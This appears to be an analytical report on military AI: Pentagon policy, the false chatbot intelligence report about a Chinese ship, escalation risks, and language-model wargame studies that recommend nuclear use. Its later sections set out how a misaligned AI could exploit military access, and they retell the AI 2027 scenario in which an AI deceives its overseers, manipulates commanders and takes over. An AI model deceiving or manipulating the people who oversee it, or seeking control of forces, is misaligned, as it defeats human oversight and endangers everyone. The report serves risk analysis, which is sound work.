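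Armed forces are quickly gaining experience with AI, but mostly in uses where mistakes can go unnoticed. Users of GenAI.mil sent it tens of millions of prompts in its first five months, according to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*. Unlike a carrier crew, who see at once when a landing goes badly, an analyst may never find out that a plausible summary was false.

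People may even get worse at checking a system's output as they gain experience. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton business school research in which people who used language models spent less and less time examining the results. Some followed the model when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". The participants were not soldiers in combat, but the pattern resembles what Hawley saw in Patriot crews.

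Armed forces can order work to stop, and their power to do so is in some ways stronger than a company's because their members must obey orders. It is unclear who would give such an order for an AI model. SUBSAFE's experts can hold back a submarine worth billions of dollars. The equivalent for AI would be an office that could withdraw a model from every unit on the day somebody found a serious fault, even in the middle of a war.

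SUBSAFE doesn't try to make submarines safe in every respect, and this narrow scope would be easier to copy than its stable design. A similar rule for intelligence reports could forbid sending out any report with AI-generated findings until a named person has compared each finding with the original documents. This would work whichever model the analyst used.

### Directive 3000.09

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last rewrote in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after significant changes, including those that come from machine learning.

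Some weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before the forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews if there is an urgent military need.

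The directive does not ban any kind of autonomous weapon or require a human to approve each attack, though many people believe it bans weapons that kill without a human decision. It exempts several kinds of autonomous weapon from senior review, including those that only attack targets an operator has picked and supervised systems that defend ships or bases against sudden attack. Aegis and Patriot fall largely within these exemptions. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. It also does not cover a chatbot that summarises intelligence, because a chatbot is not a weapon.

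The Pentagon is now supposed to be rewriting its policy on autonomy in weapons. In June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that replaced the Biden administration's National Security Memorandum 25. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists four aims for the memorandum, including faster adoption and "assurance", which means that AI systems should be reliable, controllable and safe from interference. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg article, reports that the memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy. That period ended in early September, and it is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon has finished.

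A new text that changed the definition of an autonomous weapon could change a great deal, because the definition determines which systems get a senior review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the current definitions while keeping their basic structure.

The Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an English version of the Bloomberg article. The new doctrine says that humans initiate actions at present, but it anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it acknowledges serious moral and legal problems but provides no rules for handling them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human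 is always involved in critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

### Fewer people to do the testing

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the armed services were testing their own weapons and had a strong incentive to pass them. The office checks whether the tests are realistic and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said the office duplicated work done elsewhere and the change would save more than $300 million a year.

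The services still have their own testers, so military testing has not stopped. But having a second group examine the same weapon is the kind of duplication the Berkeley researchers found on carriers, and it is most useful when the second group does not report to the first. The cut came seven months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil.

The number of staff who work on preventing civilian deaths has also fallen. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, complained to Hegseth about people leaving these posts, citing an evaluation the Pentagon's inspector general finished in May 2026. These staff would help discover whether AI had led to a bad strike, though they do not test AI themselves.

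The Pentagon is creating new organisations to use autonomous weapons. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth ordered a single manager for uncrewed systems in the summer. He later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and a memo setting deadlines for it followed after two months, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command could develop the expertise that Scharre found among Aegis crews if its members stay long enough. But it would also have an interest in getting its weapons approved, which is the problem Congress wanted independent testers to solve.

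### The false report about a Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN in September 2026, describes how a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military which said that the ship, in the Middle East, was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The United States was fighting partly to keep such weapons from Iran, so commanders took the report very seriously.

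*How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, The Indian Express' retelling of a CNN story, traces the mistake to an analyst at US Special Operations Command. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, which had come from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

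The finished report looked like any other, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed teams were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked closely at the intelligence and discovered the chatbot's part in it. They called off the operation before anyone boarded, and the ship sailed on. CNN's sources described the report as "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

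Much about the case remains uncertain. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that the account rests on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The government's internal tools may differ little from commercial ones; a former senior official quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* called them "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". TechRadar reports that nobody has explained what checks the report went through before it reached the boarding teams.

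Defenders of the military can say that the safeguards worked. Somebody doubted the report, had the standing to question it and stopped an operation that was already under way. A carrier crew does much the same when it waves off a bad landing. A boarding also might not have caused a war, since both governments would have had time to talk before anyone fired at a warship.

The timing weakens this defence. On a carrier, the sailor who lost the tool reported it himself, before anyone was in danger. Here the analyst, whoever else handled the report and the commanders who planned the operation all missed the error, and the last people who could catch it did so when planes were already in the air. This fits the pattern Perrow described, because the chatbot had mixed its sources in a way that readers could not see, and the war left little time to ask about them. Using AI to format the report made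 matters worse by removing any roughness that might have made a reader suspicious.

One near miss cannot show how often such errors happen, because false reports that officers catch on the first day, or that nobody ever catches, do not become news. CNN's sources said that AI systems had also invented things elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, they blamed pressure to produce reports faster and the lack of a common standard for checking AI's answers. Several thought younger analysts trusted the tools too readily.

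When one part of intelligence work speeds up, the rest comes under pressure to keep up. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* explains that an analyst can now get results in seconds but may still wait hours or days for colleagues to confirm the sources and approve the report. In a war, that wait looks like a delay to be removed, but it is also when people find mistakes.

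An American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and some reports said that an AI targeting system had used old map data. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who hold humans responsible. Both accounts could be true, since the *Vincennes* and Patriot investigators found errors by people who were relying on machines.

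Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first large AI programme, Project Maven, thinks a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, The Decoder reports in *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He said the military had neglected the work of choosing targets for two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, by the time the military began using AI for this work, it had already lost many of the experts who could have corrected the AI's mistakes.

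Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked inspectors general to investigate both cases and publish more of what they find. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. A public investigation would let every unit learn from one unit's mistake. Sagan found that secrecy often prevented this kind of learning. The Pentagon's part in these cases would be investigated by its inspector general, whose office Hegseth began to overhaul in 2025. House Oversight Democrats (2025) objected that inspectors general depend on whistleblowers, and demanded the documents behind his changes.

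## How military AI could start or widen a war

The chatbot that invented nuclear cargo on a Chinese ship nearly caused an unwanted confrontation. Military AI could also cause *escalation*, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict, by reacting faster than people can intervene, raising a false alarm, misleading the people it advises, or frightening a rival into striking first. Even a system that isn't misaligned and does exactly what its designers asked can start a war.

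### Machines reacting to machines

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by nearly a tenth and recovered most of the loss within the hour. A fund had set a computer program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and sold them to each other within seconds, and prices collapsed. The fall ended after the Chicago exchange automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

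Paul Scharre and other writers on autonomous weapons use this "flash crash" to explain what they call a *flash war*, in which the automatic systems of two armed forces trigger each other before anyone can stop them. Suppose American and Chinese drones patrol the same stretch of sea, and each side has programmed its drones to answer any attack with 20% more force than the attacker used. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires. The tenth reply is about six times as strong as the first shot (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2). Drones that replied in two seconds would reach that point in 20 seconds, whereas if a commander spent ten minutes approving each reply, it would take 100 minutes, long enough for either government to call a halt.

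No one can pause a war for both sides, as an exchange can pause trading, or undo the sinking of a ship. Armed forces still have a strong reason to remove the delay that human decisions add. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue that plans to keep people involved in every decision are unrealistic because future battles will move too fast. They quote Frank Kendall, then the Air Force secretary, who said, "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

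No flash war has happened so far. One would require both sides to let machines retaliate without human approval, and the fighting would have to spread beyond the machines. Today's automatic defences mostly shoot at incoming missiles and do not attack the country that launched them. Physical limits also slow the fighting, because ships take hours or days to arrive and launchers run out of ammunition. Cyberattacks come closest to the conditions of the 2010 stock market flash crash, because they cross networks in a fraction of a second. Governments could also build in something like the brief trading pause in Chicago that helped stop the crash, for example by letting drones shoot down other drones but never fire on a ship with a crew.

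### False alarms in 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, but the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing and ended the alert within minutes.

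Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in a Soviet bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983 when a new satellite system reported one American missile launch, then four more. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed the warning on sunlight reflecting off clouds.

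The NORAD officers compared one instrument with another, which a computer could also do. Petrov's contribution is harder to automate, because he asked whether the alarm made sense given what he knew about American strategy. Some arithmetic shows why that question matters. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 100,000. The warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm one night in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is

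0.00001 ÷ (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%.

A machine can do this calculation, but someone has to supply the initial probability of a nuclear attack. That probability cannot be estimated from past cases, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack on a nuclear-armed rival. It also rises during a crisis, and estimating by how much requires political judgement.

Petrov's story is easy to exaggerate. He could not launch anything himself, his superiors might have doubted the warning too, and he later said he had been only about half sure. The crew of the *Vincennes* also had minutes to judge an apparent threat, and they shot down an airliner. If someone in Petrov's position had mistaken a false alarm for a real attack, the error might have left nobody alive to record it, so the surviving stories probably make human judgement look better than it is.

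AI could take away the means of checking that people had in both cases. The officers in 1979 could look at the data from separate sensors. If a system merged all the sensor data into a single estimate that an attack was 97% likely, a commander would have nothing to check it against.

### Advice that people trust too much

A decision-support system can do harm without controlling a weapon if people act on its advice. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, warn that officials may come to carry out an AI's proposals with so little thought that the AI is effectively in charge.

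AI may have contributed to the American strike on the school in Minab. The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'* cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigators blamed outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on the Maven system. This is a second-hand account of an internal review, and outdated maps can lead to mistaken strikes without any AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had the wrong location for their target. China accepted an apology and compensation. If the same mistake happened during a crisis over Taiwan, China might retaliate before hearing an explanation.

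Analysts who check a model's answer with colleagues get little protection against error if the colleagues use the same model. They may all get the same wrong answer and treat their agreement as confirmation.

AI errors could affect nuclear decisions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a Pentagon strategy to connect sensors and commanders across all the armed services and use AI to interpret the data. One of the strategy's five lines of work is to bring nuclear command and communications into the same effort. A president with ten minutes to decide whether to launch would depend on an account of the attack that AI had helped put together, even though the strategy does not give AI the launch decision itself.

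### Fear of losing nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed country deters attack by being able to hit back. It protects that ability by hiding missiles in submarines and moving them on lorries. AI could make these missiles easier to find, because it can search satellite images, radar data and sonar recordings much faster than analysts.

Suppose a country has 200 missiles on lorries. A surprise attack that destroyed 90% of them would leave 20, enough to kill millions of people. One that destroyed 99% would leave two, which missile defences might stop. The country cannot tell how good the enemy's AI is, so it may assume the worst. It might prepare to launch as soon as it received a warning, or let local commanders fire if they lost contact with the capital. Either would make a false alarm more dangerous. In a crisis, its leaders might decide to fire before an attack could destroy any of the missiles.

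Military AI could start or widen a war even if it doesn't work, because a government might act out of fear of it. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn made this point in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a RAND paper based on workshops with nuclear and AI experts. Reassuring a frightened government has become harder since New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026.

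Automation can reduce the pressure to strike first. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which would let a small crew in a bunker order retaliation if nuclear explosions had cut them off from their leaders. Leaders who trusted it had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. In 2019, the defence scholars Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed that the United States consider a similar system that used AI. Such a system would have to be almost immune to false signals, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions.

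### Language models in invented wars

In 2023, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing language models for military planning. Researchers soon began studying how the models responded to invented crises.

Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model govern eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace negotiations to a full nuclear attack. They ran the simulation ten times for each combination of five models and three starting scenarios. All five models escalated at first, even in the scenario that began without a conflict. In that scenario, about 0.2% of the actions that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose were nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one in any scenario. A form of GPT-4 without safety training launched nuclear attacks in about 7% of its actions, once with the explanation "We have it! Let's use it."

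*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the president in a fictional stand-off between an American aircraft carrier's group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Three models then simulated teams with the same briefing. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for the newer GPT-4o. All three models were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let an AI weapon pick targets. The simulated advisers hardly argued with one another, and describing them as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to their recommendations.

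Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, thought these warnings were overdone. They repeated part of the first experiment with a small model, Mistral 7B, and told it to list ways to de-escalate before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Making its answers less random also reduced escalation. They concluded that calls to restrict such models were premature. But they tested only one model and did not measure whether countries that escalated less still achieved their goals. A general could also delete the instruction if he thought it was making him lose the war.

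The models in these early studies are now obsolete. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. Their options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one.

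In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other country. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when they were losing. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and won none of those games against other models. When it had a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. It reached all-out nuclear war twice. Payne writes that simulated accidents caused this both times, but some of his footnotes describe all-out war as the model's own choice.

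The game's rules explain some of this violence. The side that chose the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Mutual destruction ended a game only if both sides launched everything on the same turn. In some scenarios, leaders were also told that the opportunity might never come again. A person playing to win under these rules might use nuclear weapons too, but no humans played the game for comparison.

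*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The prompt demanded victory and did not mention victims. Four of the models recommended a nuclear strike in at least 83% of runs, whatever the circumstances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less ready to recommend one, and its advice depended on the language. When its country was already winning, it recommended a strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, it did so in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. An armed force that tested a model in only one language would not know how it behaved in another.

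*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the largest study, had less alarming results. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were crises in which the model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but the models threatened to use them in 8% to 22%.

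The models often answered the same question differently. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times and got the same answer every time for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear threat or attack in some runs and neither in others. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (10%), though this may partly reflect the two countries' real policies.

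GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 studies, so its results show how much depends on the test.

| Study | Situation | How often GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision, five options | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Long contest with a nuclear rival | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Contest with a fixed end | Every game |
| Touchent | One decision, no retaliation possible | 93–100% of runs |

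Some of the difference between the studies' results comes from whether they count nuclear use per turn or per game. A model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about a third of 20-turn games (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%). The rest comes from incentives, deadlines and wording, all of which would vary in a real war.

These percentages don't measure how likely an AI adviser is to start a war. In a real command, officers would question the recommendation, and leaders would fear for their own cities. A military version of a model would also have different instructions, tools and documents. The games are useful for catching unreliable models before anyone depends on them. A model that recommends a nuclear threat one time and negotiations the next, given the same facts, is a poor adviser even if both answers are defensible.

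Better models may not solve the problem. Fujimoto and Benz cite Xu and colleagues (2025), who found that stronger reasoning did not stop models from making catastrophic choices in simulations. The most useful experiment would give an AI adviser to some teams of officers but not others, and compare how far each group escalated.

### How AI could make war less likely

People also start wars by mistake, so a fair comparison is between AI and tired, frightened officers who have too little information. An AI that checked every sensor against the others might have recognised the 1979 alarm as false in seconds. Better target identification could prevent another mistake like the *Vincennes* shooting down an airliner, and the retaliation that might follow.

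Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, made the argument about identification in 2021. According to The Western Journal, he cited an analysis of civilian casualties caused by US forces in Afghanistan, which found that roughly half of those it examined resulted from misidentified targets. Later in the same article, a defence researcher describes this as half of the civilians killed, although casualties normally include the wounded. The figure also covers only human mistakes and doesn't show that AI would make fewer.

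If AI prevented half of those misidentifications and changed nothing else, civilian casualties would fall by a quarter. But armed forces also want AI so that they can strike more targets. If they struck twice as many, casualties would be 50% higher than before (0.75 × 2 = 1.5).

AI's speed can give leaders more time to decide as well as less. A missile takes about half an hour to fly from Russia to the United States. If AI cut the time needed to assess a warning from five minutes to one, the president would have four more minutes to think. That would help only if commanders left the extra time to the president instead of using it to launch their own missiles sooner.

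The safest design would be an AI that could cast doubt on a warning but never issue one. Its worst mistake would be to dismiss a real attack, and a country with missile submarines at sea could still retaliate afterwards. An AI that can raise the alarm by itself offers earlier warning, but each false alarm could lead someone to make the wrong decision.

### How large the harm could be

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Matthijs Maas, Kayla Lucero-Matteucci and Di Cooke asked which uses of military AI could cause a global catastrophe. They compared swarms of autonomous weapons with AI that affects nuclear forces and concluded that the nuclear danger was considerably greater.

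Some campaigners regard small autonomous drones as potential weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch thousands without a pilot for each. Maas and his co-authors took this seriously but doubted that swarms could cause a global catastrophe in the near term. They thought cost and limits on production made drones a poor substitute for the weapons of mass destruction that states already have.

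A rough calculation suggests that a large state could afford enough drones to kill ten million people but would struggle to build and use them. If one drone in ten killed somebody, the attack would take 100 million drones, costing $50 billion at $500 each. Ukraine, one of the world's biggest producers, made only about two million drones in 2024. The attacker would also have to store, transport and launch the drones while people took shelter and shot back. Production is growing quickly, so these limits are less reassuring than they were in 2023. Drones that could pick out members of one ethnic group might also make massacres easier, even if the deaths fell far short of ten million.

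Countries could fight a nuclear war with the weapons they already have. Maas and his co-authors describe six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make such a war more likely. These include automating launch decisions, giving commanders misleading advice and attacking command systems through computer networks. In 2022, the climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through famine after soot blocked the sunlight. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this. Even without famine, the explosions could kill tens of millions.

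Autonomous weapons could therefore do most of their damage indirectly, if a clash between drones grew into a war between nuclear powers. Even a small increase in that risk could matter. If the chance of nuclear war is 0.5% a year and military AI raises it by a tenth, to 0.55%, that adds about one percentage point over 20 years to *m*, the danger that armed forces themselves create. In the formula's starting example, an increase of one point was enough to cancel the benefit of making armies 50% better at stopping a hostile AI.

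### Human control of nuclear launch

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries had said so together. They did not sign a treaty, define "control" or arrange any inspections. In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues still counted both countries among the seven nuclear-armed states that had made some such commitment. The others are Russia, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. Israel and North Korea are not on the list.

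American law contains a similar principle. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions, but it attaches no penalty to that policy. Congress did not pass a stricter 2023 bill from Representative Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey, which would have banned spending federal money on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

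The Biden administration also issued rules alongside National Security Memorandum 25 that prohibited agencies from using AI to remove humans from critical steps in nuclear decisions. It has been unclear whether those rules still apply since President Trump replaced the memorandum. The 2025 act is more secure because a president cannot repeal it alone.

These commitments cover the final decision but much less of what leads up to it. A president could order a launch because one AI had raised a false alarm and another had recommended retaliation, and a human would still have made the decision. A stronger commitment would require confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor and guarantee that officers could see the original data.

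Other countries would have trouble checking any such promise. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors distinguished banned Soviet missiles from permitted ones by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz say that nothing comparable exists for AI. An inspector could confirm that an officer sits at the console, but not whether the officer ever disagrees with the machine.

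## What a misaligned system gains from military access

An officer who never disagrees with a machine is more dangerous if the machine is misaligned. Military AI could start a war even when it works as its designers intended, but an AI with its own aims could also use the armed forces to achieve them. How much it could do depends on its *military access*, meaning the data, command channels, weapons and freedom to act that the forces have given it.

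A misaligned AI might gain more from advising commanders than from controlling weapons, though weapons are the more obvious kind of access. With control of 500 attack drones, it could do terrible damage in an afternoon, but it would then need people to recharge and rearm them. It could influence a whole army by summarising a general's intelligence reports and drafting his orders, and the soldiers who followed those orders would handle their own fuel and ammunition.

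### How war could loosen control

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) asks whether wars other than those between great powers make loss of control over AI more likely. These include civil wars, proxy wars and a great power's wars against weaker opponents. Such wars are common. Researchers counted 61 conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

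A government that is losing a war may not wait for months of safety testing, and may connect its command, supply or intelligence systems to an AI it would have rejected in peacetime. War also makes speed, scale and autonomy more valuable, so commanders have a reason to give the AI more access. More information would help a misaligned AI understand its situation, and being able to issue commands would help it pursue its aims. If it could also act without approval, people might take a long time to notice that anything was wrong.

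War could then make the problem harder to find and fix. Leaders who think an early lead in AI will decide the war may build AI into systems that are difficult to replace later. Several armies' AI systems may also react to each other and fail in ways that none of them would alone. Outside experts may be unable to enter the war zone, or to prove that a rogue AI caused what they see. Even with proof, there may be no government with both the authority and the troops to reach the computers it runs on.

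Kempkey and colleagues think the case for increased access is strongest in fragile states after years of fighting. A government that has lost most of its experienced officials might ask an AI to manage rations, conscription and artillery supplies. Soon there may be nobody left who can do these jobs without the AI, or tell whether it is doing them properly.

These effects would multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a peacetime army has a 1% chance of deploying a misaligned AI, a 25% chance of failing to catch it, and then a 10% chance of a disaster. The overall chance is

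0.01 × 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025%.

If war doubled all three numbers, the risk would rise eightfold to 0.2%, whereas doubling only one would double the risk.

The paper gives several reasons why war might change less than this. Armies may be more cautious about unproven systems in wartime, because a failure could lose a battle. If making an AI safe sacrifices little speed or performance, nobody has much reason to skip it. Commanders could give an AI more access and still require human approval and audits. AI might even strengthen a weak state by improving its records and reducing corruption. Satellite images are also making war zones easier to watch.

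Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether these wars add much to the pressure that AI competition already creates. The Pentagon's experience suggests that peacetime competition can create enough pressure on its own. In January 2026, before that year's war with Iran, the Pentagon called for new models within 30 days of their release.

The evidence for the whole pathway is thin. Kempkey and colleagues call it the most speculative part of their paper and decline to put numbers on it. The pathway also assumes that the countries or militias involved can get highly capable AI. Its best-supported step is that war encourages autonomy in weapons. By 2025, Ukrainian units were using software that let a group of drones coordinate an attack among themselves, but a human operator still chose the target, and software of this kind is far too limited to plan a takeover. The paper's examples of real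 loss of control are the AI agent incidents of 2026, which happened during testing, not in a war.

### The military build-up in AI 2027

AI 2027 describes in much more detail how competition could lead governments to give a misaligned AI control of their armed forces. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In one of its two endings, "race", a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. As a scenario, it can show how such events might fit together, but it provides no evidence that they will happen.

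The military's role starts small. In late 2026, the Department of Defense increases its contracts with OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the AI race, for cyber operations, data analysis and research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models, and military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. By August, the president is asking whether it is safe to connect such AIs to military command networks. OpenBrain assures him that its systems are obedient and extensively tested.

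According to a note in AI 2027, the armed forces have not yet connected the latest models to those networks, though they have tried older ones in surveillance and data analysis. The president could have kept the latest models off the networks until someone other than OpenBrain had tested them.

A few officials plan for a rogue AI. They fear that it might escape and ally with a foreign enemy, so they agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centres. But OpenBrain's next model, Agent-4, doesn't need to escape, because it can gain more by staying and earning people's trust.

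In the AI 2027 scenario, researchers find signs in the autumn that Agent-4 is working against them. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. According to the summary, the company leaders and senior defence officials who decide would lose a lot of power if they slowed down. They also worry about the Chinese project, which is only two months behind.

A month later, China is three months behind and its leader is frightened, partly because his own researchers have argued that the AIs are misaligned. He offers unprecedented concessions for a pause, but the American president refuses because the United States is winning. The Americans had carried on in October because China was so close, and now they carry on because it is falling behind. If a narrow lead and a growing lead are both reasons to continue, there will never be a good time to stop while the two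 countries are competing.

By then Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, to serve its own interests. In 2028, Agent-5 convinces American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and promises them defences within months. The commanders overcome their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop, while Chinese AIs persuade China's leaders to do the same. Both countries set up special zones where AI directs the building of factories, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month. Most of the new capacity goes into building more factories.

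In 2029, the two countries agree to end their arms build-up and to replace both AIs with a single successor, which secretly serves the old AIs' aims. A year later, the successor releases biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors.

An American general could still have refused the build-up in 2028, but he would have needed information about Chinese weapons that didn't depend on Agent-5. Officers prevented the boarding of the Chinese ship by going back to the original intelligence, which shows why such information matters.

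AI 2027 describes December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of control, and the weapons build-up begins only after that. Agent-5, the scenario's misaligned AI, gains control mainly by being useful and trusted. At first it avoids an open coup because people could probably still switch it off. The build-up removes that danger by giving it factories and robots that humans could not defeat.

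### How the scenario has held up

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, an AI that outperforms the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, but when they published it, one of them thought 2030 was a better guess. In July 2025, they added a note that pushed their model's median date back by a year and a half. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) brought Kokotajlo's own estimate forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. That estimate is for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

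In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that real progress was at about 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Its forecast timelines were slightly shorter than before, but they assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. The race ending makes a similar assumption about politics, since people in it never choose to slow down when they could.

The update also concedes that the chapter "China Wakes Up" has not come true. There is no sign that China has merged its AI projects or made acquiring chips a top priority. This especially weakens the military part of the story, because fear of China drives most of the American decisions.

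The real Pentagon has adopted AI more widely than the fictional one. By May 2026 it had agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, while in the story its contracts with one company only start to grow late that year. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is closer to the real industry in this respect, because OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it.

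### Would an AI need the army's weapons?

Some people who worry about AI takeover think military access hardly matters. In one online exchange, they imagined an AI warship shelling its own country's coast. In their view, nearly all the danger came from building an AI that could plan and carry out such an attack, and putting it on a warship only made the attack easier. They argued that an AI that could kill everyone would have to be able to make its own chips, and that an AI that can do that can also make guns. Training an AI to aim a gun, they said, does not bring it closer to making chips. They added that armed forces have good reason to want AI that follows orders exactly.

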